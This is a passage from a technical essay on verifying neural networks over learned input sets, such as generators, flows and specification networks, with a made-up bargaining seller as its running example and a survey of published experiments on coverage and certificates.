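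The tests covered a table of credit applicants and photographs of birds. The language models identified the right object and the right change in 85 to 100% of cases. Finding the relevant column in the table was then a simple lookup and always succeeded. In the photographs, the best single setting located the object correctly only 55% of the time. At least one setting was right in 83% of cases, but the user would still have to know which one.

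The made-up seller resembles the credit table because its three inputs have names and fixed positions, so a requirement about what happens "if the buyer lowers its offer" would be easy to translate. But the method needs a concrete example in which to find the object, so each query covers only variations on one given input. The method would therefore make recorded negotiations easier to check, but it wouldn't extend the proof to every negotiation. Elboher and colleagues describe how the method might work for audio, but they didn't test it on text.

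If the text is mistranslated, the verifier gives a correct answer to the wrong question. In their introduction, "applicants younger than 50" becomes an age of at most 50, which includes people who are exactly 50. That error only makes the property slightly stronger. But if "until the deadline" became t < 1, the query would omit the final round, when the made-up seller's ask is lowest.

### Certificates from random messages

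When a negotiator is too large for any verifier, its owner can still sample. The owner chooses a probability distribution over messages, for instance by giving each option in a grammar a probability, draws n messages independently and counts how often the negotiator breaks its limit. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n draws without a violation, the owner can therefore state with 95% confidence that

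p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 1,000 messages the bound is about 0.3%, and for 100,000 it is about 0.003%. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the model, so it works for a language model with billions of parameters.

The result holds on average over the chosen distribution, not for every message. Suppose one of the grammar's 270,027 messages makes the negotiator sell below its floor. If all messages are equally likely, 1,000 random draws will miss it more than 99.6% of the time, and the certificate will still be accurate because the true failure rate is far below 0.3%. But a buyer who discovers that message can send it every time. The guarantee is therefore useful when buyers write roughly as the distribution assumes, but it offers little protection against a buyer who searches for a weakness.

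Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but it gives a guarantee about messages close to a particular one. A program makes many randomly altered copies of the message, runs the classifier on each and takes the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, no change within a certain distance of the original can overturn it. Researchers have applied this method to larger models such as BERT and Alpaca. In most of the work that Casadio and colleagues list, the guarantee has a 0.1% to 5% chance of being wrong. It also covers only the majority answer, so the owner would have to deploy the voting version of the classifier.

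This kind of stability can be the wrong property for a negotiator. If the permitted changes include adding or removing "can't", a certificate of stability means that the seller gives the same answer to "I accept 40" and "I can't accept 40".

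## How can a generative model serve as the input set?

A generative model learns from examples and produces new ones that resemble them. An owner who can't write down the rules of a negotiation but has thousands of records could train such a model and define X as everything it can produce. Unlike neighbourhoods, the model can also fill the space between records, and it can preserve relationships between the input numbers that a box can't represent.

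The generator G turns a vector z of latent variables, often random noise, into an input for the policy. Connecting the two makes one longer network, f(G(z)). The owner chooses a simple latent set Z, such as a cube, and asks an ordinary verifier to prove that

f(G(z)) ≥ 0.4 for every z in Z.

A successful proof covers X = {G(z) : z in Z}, even if nobody can describe that set in any other way.

### A generator for the made-up seller

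Suppose training produced the following generator, in which each of the three latent variables ranges from 0 to 1:

t = z1, b1 = 0.1 + 0.8z2, b2 = b1 − 0.1 + 0.2z3.

The first latent variable sets the time on the clock, and the second sets the buyer's previous offer, between $10 and $90. The third sets how much the latest offer differs from the previous one, from $10 lower to $10 higher. A real generator could have thousands of learned weights, and nobody could work out its behaviour just by reading the formula.

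Here b1 − b2 equals 0.1 − 0.2z3, which is never more than 0.1. The ask is therefore

f(G(z)) = 0.9 − 0.4z1 − 0.3 max(0, 0.1 − 0.2z3) ≥ 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.03 = 0.47.

The seller's lowest ask is $47, which occurs when the buyer lowers its offer by $10 in the last round. The input (1, 1, 0), which caused the spurious violation in the box, is not in X because no z in the cube produces it.

A verifier using plain intervals would not find this proof. With b1 between 0.1 and 0.9 and b2 between 0 and 1, the intervals allow a drop of 0.9 and give a bound of 0.23, which is a false alarm. Cutting the range of z2 into quarters raises the bound to 0.41, and a method that keeps b1 − b2 as an expression in z gets 0.47 without splitting. A trained generator adds layers in which a verifier can lose information about how the inputs are related, so the joined network can be harder to verify even though X is smaller.

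Unlike most generators, this one can also be inverted. For any input, z2 = (b1 − 0.1)/0.8 and z3 = (b2 − b1 + 0.1)/0.2. For a buyer who has raised its offer from $30 to $45 halfway through, z is (0.5, 0.25, 1.25). The last number is outside the cube, so the proof doesn't cover this ordinary negotiation. Letting z3 go up to 1.25 would include it. An owner who uses a generator therefore determines what X contains both by training G and by choosing Z.

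### Gaps and thin sets

The networks that people use as generators are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in z makes only a small change in G(z). If Z is in one piece, X must be too. On the site where buyers must either repeat their offer or raise it by at least $5, a generator that produces both kinds of offer will therefore also produce forbidden ones. As z moves from a point that produces a repeated offer to one that produces a $5 raise, the raise passes through every amount in between, including $3. The owner could avoid this by training one generator for repeated offers and another for raises, and running a proof for each.

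A generator often has far fewer latent variables than outputs. Suppose the policy receives all 20 of the buyer's offers, and a generator produces them from two latent variables, the opening offer and a constant raise per round. If the raise is non-negative, every history it produces satisfies the rule against lower offers, and the verifier has only two variables to search. But X is a two-dimensional surface in a 20-dimensional space. If a buyer departs from the pattern by one cent in one round, the resulting history is outside X, even though the site permits the offer.

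The owner could enlarge the input set by letting each offer differ slightly from the generated one. That adds 20 variables to the search and brings back some histories that break the rules.

### A decoder in front of a classifier

Engineers who verify ordinary software often model the program's environment, so that they check it only against inputs it could receive. They usually write these models by hand. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) introduce DFV, a method that trains a generative model to do the same job for neural networks that process images.

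Most of their generators come from variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE consists of two networks trained together, an encoder that compresses an image into a few latent variables and a decoder that reconstructs the image from them. Training also pushes the latent variables towards a standard normal distribution, so the decoder can turn random samples from that distribution into new images. DFV keeps only the decoder and puts it in front of the network to be verified.

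A normal distribution has no outer limit, so Toledo and colleagues cut it off at c standard deviations. A ball would be the natural shape, but the verification tools need linear constraints, so they use the cube that encloses it, [−c, c]^d for d latent variables. They say that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution, but that figure is for a single latent variable, and the share falls as d grows. With c = 3, the cube covers 99.5% of the distribution for two latent variables, as in their main experiment, but only about 25% for 512, the number in their largest models.

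The main experiment used a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. It had to satisfy 20 properties, such as ranking "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it labels a picture "sneaker". Toledo and colleagues ran seven tools five times on each property, with a limit of one hour per run. Three were verifiers, and four were attack programs, which look for violations but can't prove that there are none. To make the decoder simple enough for every tool, the researchers gave it two latent variables and one hidden layer of 24 units.

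The attack programs' counterexamples looked like random noise without the decoder, but with it most looked somewhat like boots, trousers or sandals. Toledo and colleagues measured this by scoring each picture on how closely a larger VAE could reconstruct it. With the decoder, the median score rose from below 0.1 to above 0.6, and the generated pictures tended to score higher than real test images. However, a high score doesn't mean that the generator covers a wide range of images. In a later comparison, generators with only one or two latent variables scored slightly higher than the rest, which Toledo and colleagues attributed to less varied images.

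The decoder helped much less with proofs. The appendix to *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* gives these counts for the verifiers, out of 100 runs each:

| Verifier | Violations without decoder | Violations with decoder | Timeouts and errors with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 59 | 7 | 93 |
| VeriNet | 49 | 2 | 98 |
| nnenum | 61 | 64 | 11 |

That leaves 25 runs of nnenum with the decoder. The main text counts them as proofs, but the appendix lists them as "unknown" and records no proofs for any tool. Depending on which is correct, the verifiers' 300 runs with the decoder produced either 25 proofs, all by nnenum, or none.

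Toledo and colleagues conclude that adding the decoder has no major effect on running time, but they compare only the runs that found a counterexample. Timeouts rose from 40 to 93 for Neurify and from 51 to 98 for VeriNet.

They tested 93 generative models. On the other 92, they used only one attack program, largely because the verifiers couldn't handle the larger networks. These tests therefore contain no proofs, but they show how much the results depend on the choice of generator and latent set. With one decoder, the attack found violations in 25 of 100 runs when c was 0.25 and in 95 when c was 1.25. The classifier and the properties were the same throughout.

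The last two generators produced images for DroNet, a network with about 475,000 units that steers a drone. The ten properties tested limit how sharply the drone may turn at a given predicted risk of collision. The attack found violations of all ten without a generator, six with a VAE's decoder in front of DroNet, and two with the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Both generators were trained on the same collection of images. The violations missing with the GAN may lie outside the set of images it can generate, or the attack may have failed to find them.

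### Generators that take a known state

DFV's latent variables have no stated meaning, so the user can't ask about a particular kind of situation. *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2022) makes the state of the system an input to the generator. The controller in the paper steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. As Ladner and colleagues describe the network, the generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. It turns these four numbers into an image for the controller, so the verifier searches four inputs instead of one for every pixel.

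This generator is a learned substitute for the encoding e, which nobody can write down for camera images. Two of its inputs are physical quantities, so a requirement can refer to them. For example, the requirement could be that the controller always steers back towards the centre line when the aircraft is more than a certain distance from it.

A similar generator might help with a seller that reads messages. It would take the buyer's true offer and some latent variables for wording, and produce the vector of a message that makes that offer. The owner could then try to prove that the seller extracts the right price whatever the wording. In the earlier example, the seller read "I can't do 50, but I'd pay 30" as an offer of $50. The proof would cover this mistake only if the generator had learned to produce vectors for sentences like that one. Because the generator is continuous, it would also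 produce vectors that don't correspond to any sentence.

At least three networks in the 2026 verification competition have a built-in generator, including the taxiing network. For that network, the verifier has to check whether the controller stays within a margin of a simple linear formula in each region of states. In another set of problems, a generator draws an image for a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance while that distance and the latent variables vary within small ranges. The images are at most 64 by 64 pixels. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, was entered in all of these problems, so the best current verifier at least accepts joined networks of this kind.

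The remaining set of problems builds on work by Wu and colleagues on real-world changes rather than small arbitrary changes to each pixel. The generator takes an image of a digit and a latent description of how to slant it. A separate network computes the average slant for that image, and the latent set is a ball around this average. The classifier must recognise the digit in every resulting image. A bargaining version would start from a recorded negotiation and apply every variation in haggling style that a generator had learned. The proof would cover only variations on that one record.

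### Leaving the decoder out of the proof

A generator that draws realistic images can be larger than the network it feeds, and the verifier has to analyze both. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) discusses an earlier method by Mirman and colleagues that ran into this problem. The method encodes two images, draws a straight line between them in latent space, and tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer for everything the decoder produces along the line. The proof succeeded for 23.8% of the queries on a network with 64,000 activations. To handle larger networks, Mirman and colleagues settled for a weaker statement about the probability that a random point on the line gives a correctly classified image.

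Hanspal and Lomuscio also warn that if the decoder can't generate some variation, such as a change of pose, the verifier won't check that variation, and the result may wrongly suggest that the network can handle it.

The paper's own method splits the classifier into early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and later layers, which turn the features into a label. It attaches a small invertible network, the encoding head, to the features and trains it to produce well-behaved latent variables. The verifier starts from a set Z of these variables, runs the encoding head backwards to recover the features, and passes them through the later layers. The decoder is needed only for training and for displaying counterexamples.

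They compared the two approaches on a network that classifies faces as male or female, using 100 queries about whether the label changes when the head flips. These are some of the results:

| What the verifier works through | Activations | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and classifier | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder and classifier | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
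| Largest decoder and classifier | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Inverted head and last layer | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Inverted head and more layers | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

The largest of the three decoders drew the most realistic faces by a standard measure, but the verifier proved nothing with it. Results for the same classifier also varied by row, with 39 failed queries for the small decoder and only one for the smallest encoding head. Each row defines its own set of inputs between the two faces, so the number of proofs can't show which set is right.

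Because the encoding head is invertible, an image's latent variables determine its features, which determine the label. A proof over Z therefore holds for every input whose latent variables fall in Z, even if the decoder could not generate it. Running the encoder on an input shows whether the proof covers it.

The made-up seller's ask depends only on the clock, t, and the drop in the buyer's offer, d = b1 − b2, so these two numbers can serve as its features. If Z contains every t from 0 to 1 and every d up to 0.1, the lowest ask is again 0.47. The proof now covers all inputs in the box with a drop of at most $10, including the raise from $30 to $45 that the generator left out. The owner can check whether any negotiation meets this limit by subtracting the buyer's second offer from the first.

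The disadvantage is that the network under test helps define its own input set. Hanspal and Lomuscio argue that one can treat its early layers and the head together as just another encoder. But the set still changes if retraining changes the early layers, and they acknowledge that the method may require training the original network along with the other components.

Decoded counterexamples can also mislead, because a latent-space violation that is real for the later layers may decode to an image that doesn't fool the full classifier. For faces, only 34% of the decoded counterexamples fooled it. A short search starting from each failed image raised the share to 100%.

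Most of these successes also concern a line between two images, which has one dimension. When Hanspal and Lomuscio let all the latent variables vary at once, they could prove the property only within a radius of 0.01, and for fewer than 10% of the queries. A guarantee about all bargaining situations would have to cover the whole latent set.

### Covering the most probable negotiations

With an ordinary decoder, it is hard to say how probable a generated input is, because the decoder may crowd many latent points together in one place and spread them out in another. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, use a flow instead, which is an invertible generator with as many latent variables as outputs. The probability density it gives to an input x is

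p(x) = p_latent(G⁻¹(x)) × |det J|,

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of G⁻¹, known as its Jacobian. The determinant measures how much G⁻¹ stretches or squeezes volume near x.

Abu Zaid and his co-authors choose layers for which this determinant is the same everywhere. The formula then multiplies every latent density by the same constant, so G doesn't change which points are more probable than others. G therefore maps the most probable 90% of the latent distribution exactly onto the most probable 90% of outputs. Like ReLU networks, the layers are piecewise affine (linear plus a constant on each piece), so verifiers based on linear arithmetic can handle them.

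The main building block is the additive coupling layer. It splits its input into two parts, keeps one unchanged and adds a function of it to the other:

y1 = x1, y2 = x2 + m(x1).

The function m can be any ReLU network. Subtracting m(y1) from y2 undoes the step, and the determinant is always 1. The made-up generator has a similar structure, since it computes b1 and then adds it to a multiple of z3. It scales the variables by 0.8 and 0.2, so its determinant is 0.16 everywhere.

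The most probable part of the latent distribution also has to be a shape that linear constraints can describe. With a normal distribution, it is a round ball, which they can't describe. A Laplace distribution has a density proportional to e^(−|z|) in each variable, so its most probable part is the norm ball |z1| + … + |zd| ≤ r, which is a diamond in two dimensions. The radius r(q) is the value that |z1| + … + |zd| stays below with probability q.

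For the seller at the deadline, let the generator be b1 = 0.5 + 0.05z1 and b2 = b1 + 0.05z2, where z1 and z2 are independent Laplace variables. The radius r then satisfies 1 − (1 + r)e^(−r) = q. The largest drop from b1 to b2 occurs when z1 = 0 and z2 = −r.

| Share of generated negotiations | Radius r | Largest drop in the offer | Lowest ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.68 | $8.39 | $47.48 |
| 90% | 3.89 | $19.45 | $44.17 |
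| 99% | 6.64 | $33.19 | $40.04 |
| 99.9% | 9.23 | $46.17 | $36.15 |

The property holds for the most probable 99% of what the generator produces at the deadline, but not for all of the most probable 99.9%. An owner can report this result more clearly than "proved for c = 3". But the percentages are shares of the generator's output, and they match shares of real negotiations only if the generator is accurate.

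Abu Zaid and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They trained a separate flow for each digit and several classifiers with about 90% accuracy. They then checked whether a classifier is always confident when it labels an image as a certain digit. Without a flow, the verifier found counterexamples that were noise. When the team restricted the inputs to the most typical 1% according to the flow, the verifier still found counterexamples, but these looked like a 7 and an 8.

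To measure running times, they switched to a property that did hold, which was that the classifier labels everything in the set as a 0. The proof did not cover even the most typical 1% in full, because ERAN, one of the two verifiers, needs the starting set to be a zonotope. Zonotopes are a kind of polytope that includes boxes, but in more than two dimensions these norm balls are not zonotopes. They therefore used only part of the ball.

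Both verifiers finished within seconds, and their times grew linearly as the classifier went from 1 layer to 15. Marabou, which is more exact than ERAN, was up to 70 times slower. The size of the latent set affected running time more than the depth of the classifier did. As the set grew, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a set for which ERAN completed the proof in 20 milliseconds.

As with boxes, verifiers tend to return corners of the norm ball as counterexamples, and in high dimensions these corners are very different from typical data. With 100 standard Laplace variables, the absolute values add up to about 100, so even the ball containing the most probable 1% of samples has a radius of about 78. At a corner of that ball, one variable has an absolute value of 78 and the others are zero, whereas in a typical sample the absolute values average about 1. Abu Zaid and colleagues found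 that such points often produced images unlike the training data, even though they were in the "most typical" set.

Abu Zaid and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing a latent distribution whose typical radius doesn't grow with the number of variables. This distribution fitted full-size digits better than the Laplace or normal distribution did, but it fitted worst on three artificial data sets with only two dimensions. The made-up seller has three inputs, so the Laplace distribution might suit it better. A policy that received long histories would have the same trouble with corners as the digit classifier. They know of no theorem guaranteeing that flows of this kind can approximate every distribution.

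### Recognising inputs instead of generating them

A second network can also define X by accepting or rejecting inputs. Xie and colleagues call it a specification network. The verifier searches all possible inputs for an x that the specification network accepts and for which the network under test violates the property.

An autoencoder g can recognise typical images because it learns to compress and reconstruct its training data, and usually reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly. X is then the set of inputs x for which no pixel of g(x) differs from the corresponding pixel of x by more than a tolerance ε. Raising ε admits more inputs, just as raising the radius of a latent set does.

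A specification network for the seller could accept any input in which the buyer's offer has dropped by at most 0.1. The lowest ask is 0.47, the same as with the three-variable generator. But the specification network's set fills 59.5% of the box, compared with 16% for the generator's set, which it contains. It also includes offers that rise from $5 to $95, because a specification network accepts any input that its test doesn't exclude, and this one tests only for large drops. A generator, however, leaves out any input that it hasn't learned to produce.

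The two designs also differ in how much the verifier has to search. A generator with two latent variables reduces an image to two numbers. A specification network keeps every pixel as a variable, so Xie and colleagues used small images and an autoencoder with a single hidden layer of ten units. However, running a specification network is enough to tell whether it accepts a given negotiation, whereas finding out whether an ordinary decoder can produce that negotiation requires a separate search.

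Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks with digits and traffic signs. In 2,000 of them, they checked the classifier's confidence on the images that the autoencoder accepts. The verifier found a counterexample every time, across ten tolerances and 20 confidence thresholds.

The verifier did prove another property for all ten kinds of traffic sign. The classifier gave the same answer whenever a specification network trained to detect one kind of sign recognised it. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution of the images made this easier to prove. Because the proof only shows that the two networks agree, it would also succeed if both made the same mistake. To reduce that risk, Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks, in which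 case the company that wants the certificate would no longer choose the input set.

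## How could anyone tell whether a generator covers real bargaining?

A learned input set is useful only if the owner knows how it compares with M, the set of inputs that encode a possible situation. As with a box, a proof covers every negotiation only if the generator's set X contains all of M, and every counterexample is guaranteed to be a real problem only if X contains nothing outside M. The owner can therefore rely on both proofs and counterexamples only if X equals M.

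Machine-learning researchers measure the two requirements separately. Recall, or coverage, is the share of real inputs that the generator can produce, and precision is the share of its outputs that are realistic. Toledo and colleagues note that GANs have a reputation for good precision and poor recall, and VAEs for the opposite. They also say that engineers modeling the environment of ordinary software should include too many inputs if they want a proof, and too few if they want counterexamples that can really happen. A trained generator can make both errors at once, producing some unrealistic inputs while missing some real ones.

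### Widening the seller's generator

The made-up generator produces buyers who change their offer by at most $10 per round, and over that set the seller never asks less than $47. On the site that lets buyers lower their offers, any pair of successive offers between $0 and $100 is possible. Every pair the generator produces is therefore possible there, so its precision is perfect. But its coverage is poor, because it produces only 16% of the possible pairs, if we ignore rounding to whole cents. The proof does not cover the buyer who drops from $51 to $1.

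Suppose the owner lets z3 range from −2 to 3 instead of 0 to 1. The latest offer can now be up to $50 below or above the previous one. With z = (1, 0.5125, −2), the generator produces the missing input (1, 0.51, 0.01), at which the seller asks $35. But b2 now ranges from −0.4 to 1.4, so the generator also produces offers as low as −$40 and as high as $140. The impossible input (1, 0.10, −0.40) also makes the seller ask $35, and the verifier may return either input. By volume, 57% of the violations in the widened set involve possible offers, and the rest are spurious.

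| Latent ranges | Possible pairs covered | Generated pairs that are possible | Lowest ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| z2 in [0, 1], z3 in [0, 1] | 16% | 100% | $47 |
| z2 in [0, 1], z3 in [−2, 3] | 64% | 80% | $35 |
| z2 in [−0.125, 1.125], z3 in [−4.5, 5.5] | 100% | 50% | $20 |

No choice of ranges makes the two sets equal, because the possible pairs form a square and this generator produces parallelograms. A few ReLUs could fix the last row by clipping b2 to between 0 and 1, but that fix comes from knowing the site's price limits, not from the generator's training.

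### What records of valid negotiations can't settle

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies whether a generator could learn M from examples alone. In its model, the unknown set of valid strings is one of a known, possibly infinite list of candidate sets. The generator sees random valid strings. As the number of examples grows, it should eventually produce only valid strings and be able to produce every valid string it hasn't yet seen. The paper proves that for most lists of candidates, a large class of generators can't do both, including those that predict one token at a time, as current language models do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had earlier shown that a generator can always learn to produce only valid strings if it may leave some out.

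Suppose a bargaining site has no deadline but may limit how often a buyer can lower an offer, and its owner doesn't know the limit or whether there is one. In a million records, no buyer has lowered an offer more than three times. A generator that stops at three may omit permitted negotiations, while one that allows four may produce forbidden ones. More records may raise the highest number observed, but they can't show that it is the limit.

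The theorem concerns infinite sets, but on the example marketplace M is finite, with about 950 million points. Enough random records would eventually include every point that buyers ever produce, though this could take a very long time. Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that the problem becomes solvable for any countable list of candidates if the generator is also given invalid strings labelled as such. For a negotiator, a log of rejected offers could supply these invalid examples, but only for moves that some buyer has tried.

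### Coverage within a tolerance

A generator with few latent variables produces only a thin surface in the input space, so its exact coverage is close to zero even if it is otherwise excellent.

Katz and colleagues faced this question with their taxiing generator, which produces 8-by-16-pixel runway images. They wanted to know how likely it was that the generator could produce a real image, but considered exact matches unlikely. So they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce for the same position and heading. They compared two generators small enough for a verifier to handle. One had learned to copy a larger generator and closely matched the real images in the examples they print. The other showed signs of mode collapse, which means it produced too little variety.

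These distances rank the generators, but the safety proof covers only generated images, not the real images near them. The training images also came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a generator covers other runways.

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) formally defines coverage within a tolerance. Its generator takes an image and produces altered versions of it, for example under different lighting. The resulting set has the "necessary subset property" with error δ if it contains a point within distance δ of the real altered image. Wong and Kolter prove that a VAE conditioned on the original image has this property, and that the error depends on how well the VAE was trained. In theory the error can shrink to zero, but they note that real VAEs may not achieve this. They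 measured errors of 0.11 for rotated, shifted and slanted digits, 0.005 for corrupted photographs and 0.006 for lighting changes. The theorem assumes that the training objective has reached certain thresholds, and the owner of a negotiator couldn't check this for a negotiation that hasn't happened yet.

If coverage means "within δ", the proof has to include δ as well. The property becomes

f(G(z) + e) ≥ 0.4 for every z in Z and every e whose entries are between −δ and δ.

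For the seller with the original generator, a tolerance of δ allows the previous offer to be δ higher and the latest offer δ lower than in any generated input. The clock can't go past 1, so the lowest ask is 0.47 − 0.6δ. The proof succeeds with a tolerance of 0.11 and fails with 0.12. The drop from $51 to $1 is 0.2 away from the nearest generated input, so no tolerance at which the proof succeeds is large enough to include it. A trained network may react far more sharply to small changes than this seller does, in which case a distance that looks negligible could separate an acceptable ask from an unacceptable one.

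### The corners of the latent cube

The choice of latent set Z causes a different problem when there are many latent variables. Toledo and colleagues give 99.99994% as the share of samples inside a ball of radius c = 5 in any number of dimensions, but that figure is correct only for one latent variable. In 100 dimensions, the ball contains fewer than one sample in 10¹³, because the squares of 100 standard normal variables add up to about 100, which puts a typical sample about 10 from the centre. Abu Zaid and colleagues point out that the probability of a sample being at a given distance from the centre does not fall steadily with distance, even though the density of the normal distribution does.

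The verifier searches the cube [−5, 5]¹⁰⁰, which contains about 99.994% of samples. But most of the cube is much farther from the centre than samples usually are. Its corners are 50 from the centre, five times as far as a typical sample, and a point chosen uniformly at random from the cube is about 29 away. More than 99% of samples lie within 12 of the centre, in a ball with less than 10⁻³¹ of the cube's volume. Training barely constrains the generator's output in the rest of the cube, so the output there may not be sensible, yet the verifier has to search that whole region.

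A tool that accepts polytopes could add the constraint |z1| + … + |z100| ≤ 100. This keeps about 99.9% of samples and reduces the greatest distance from the centre from 50 to about 22, still more than twice the typical distance. Toledo and colleagues largely avoided the problem in their verifier runs because they used two latent variables and c = 3, which puts the corners of the square only 4.2 from the centre.

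### People judging generated digits

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, define correctness by probability instead of requiring it over a whole latent set. They use a separate generator G_c for each digit c and feed it random noise x. A classifier C is δ-correct if, for every digit,

P(C(G_c(x)) = c) ≥ 1 − δ.

The classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every noise vector within ε of x also leads to a correctly classified image. Both definitions tolerate some failures. About 10,000 random samples are enough to estimate either probability to within roughly one percentage point, but estimating robustness also requires a proof covering the noise vectors around each sample. Each proof took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes, so Fijalkow and Gupta did not attempt a full check. They searched for violations instead and found some in under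 a minute.

The definitions assume that the generators produce a wide variety of images and that nearly all of these images are realistic. To test whether the images are realistic, Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, who correctly identified 96. All five called 63 images "near-perfect". Another 26 received at least one rating of "perturbed but clearly identifiable", 8 were hard for at least one person to identify, and 4 were "rubbish" or misidentified. These counts add up to 101, so one must be slightly off. With a sample this small, the true share of recognisable digits could be anywhere from about 90% to 99%. Fijalkow and Gupta offer no test of variety, which matters more for a proof, and instead refer to the success of GANs in general.

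They then compared accuracy on the usual test images with accuracy on generated ones. One set of generators learned from standard digits. The other also learned from copies that the researchers had rotated, sheared and shifted. These are some of the results:

| Classifier | Test images | Standard generators | Generators trained on altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard training | 99.79% | 98.89% | 92.82% |
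| Large, standard training | 99.80% | 99.38% | 93.80% |
| Large, also trained on altered copies | 99.84% | 99.25% | 97.66% |

The small classifier's error rate is 0.21% on test images, 1.11% with one set of generators and 7.18% with the other. Some of these errors may be on images that people couldn't read either. But both sets of generators are supposed to represent the same ten digits, and whether the classifier qualified for a certificate allowing 5% errors would depend on which set the owner picked.

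Fijalkow and Gupta also trained two generators on separate halves of a larger collection, each half with about 17,000 images of each digit. The two generators gave much the same results for every classifier, so Fijalkow and Gupta conclude that the choice of generator doesn't matter dramatically if it is well trained. But the halves came from the same collection, so anything missing from the collection was missing from both. If the seller's owner split the records in two, neither half would contain a drop of more than $10, and generators trained on the two halves could give much the same results while both left out the $35 sale.

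### Testing on negotiations the generator has not seen

The owner can measure coverage by setting aside some negotiation records before training. For each record, a program searches for latent variables that make the generator reproduce every round to within the tolerance. If the search fails, the negotiation counts as a miss. The search can overlook a solution, but that only makes the measured coverage lower than the true coverage.

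If n independent negotiations produce no misses, the bound for random messages applies here too. With 95% confidence, the miss rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses the same reasoning to estimate bounds inside a network. Its formula for the sample size is n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln(R), where ψ is the confidence and R is the share to cover. To be 95% confident that the generator covers at least 99.9% of negotiations, the owner needs 2,995 negotiations with no misses. One miss in 3,000 would raise the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%.

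The owner has to count whole negotiations, because rounds of the same negotiation are not independent. If the owner widens Z after seeing a miss, they have to test the wider Z on new records before reporting a clean result.

The owner can use conformal prediction to set the tolerance δ from the records instead of fixing it in advance. For each of 999 held-out negotiations, a program computes how far the worst round is from the nearest generated input. The owner sets δ to the 990th smallest of these distances. The next negotiation from the same source then has at least a 99% chance of lying within δ of the generated set. This holds however bad the generator is, but a bad generator makes δ so large that the proof fails.

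Recent papers combine conformal prediction or similar methods with generative models, but their guarantees are not the one that a proof about bargaining needs:

- *Conformal Reliability* (2026) calibrates a set in latent space and then decodes it. The decoded set has the promised coverage provided that the generative model accurately recovers the true distribution, which is the very thing in doubt.
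- *Generative Score Inference for Multimodal Data* (2026) gives a guarantee with an error term that depends on the distance between the true and generated distributions. It lists "imperfect mode coverage" as one possible source of that error.
- *Statistical Guarantees in Synthetic Data through Conformal Adversarial Generation* (2025) bounds the probability that a generated point falls inside a certain set. The guarantee doesn't concern real points that the generator never produces.
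- *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) produces sets of samples that contain at least one acceptable answer with a chosen probability. A seller needs every permitted negotiation, not one good example.

### A buyer who looks for the gaps

Like the certificate from random messages, the 3/n bound holds only for the distribution that the records came from. If no kind of negotiation becomes more than k times as common as it was, the miss rate rises to at most k times its old value. With 3,000 clean records and k = 10, the bound is about 1%. But a buyer who plans to drop from $51 to $1 does something that had almost no chance of appearing in the records, so k has no useful limit.

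An owner could imitate this buyer by paying people to look for negotiations that the site accepts but the generator can't reproduce. Each one they found would show where the generator needs more data or a larger latent set. Finding none wouldn't prove that none exist, because the next buyer may search better. A program would need a formal description of M to prove that, and an owner who had one could give it to the verifier instead of using the generator.

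### What a failed proof reveals

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use generators that change an image's brightness, blur or fog, and they concede that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. They argue that a failed proof produces a counterexample, which a person can examine to tell whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. If the generator is at fault, the counterexample may show where the generator needs more training data. If the proof succeeds, they say, the generator represents a large class of inputs on which the classifier is known to be robust.

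This works well for the widened seller generator. An offer of −$40 clearly reveals an error in the generator, while the drop from $51 to $1 reveals an error in the seller. Telling the two apart requires knowing the site's rules, because on the site that rejects lower offers, both counterexamples would be errors in the generator. It would also be harder with a vector meant to represent a buyer's message.

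The reply doesn't help with the original generator, because the proof succeeds there. The verifier produces no counterexample, so the missing $50 drop goes unnoticed. Examining failures can reveal what the generator wrongly includes, but not what it leaves out. Wu and colleagues cite the theorem by Wong and Kolter as a reason to trust that learned sets come close to real changes, but the property they verify covers only the generated images, without the tolerance that the theorem allows.

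### Latent variables that people can name

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) also say that a guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model of its surroundings is faithful. They object that a GAN's noise variables have no physical meaning, so a box of noise values "corresponds to no clear range of conditions". Their generator instead takes the vehicle's state and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, as inputs. They train it on simulated images for which these quantities are known, so that a box of latent values stands for a stated range of conditions.

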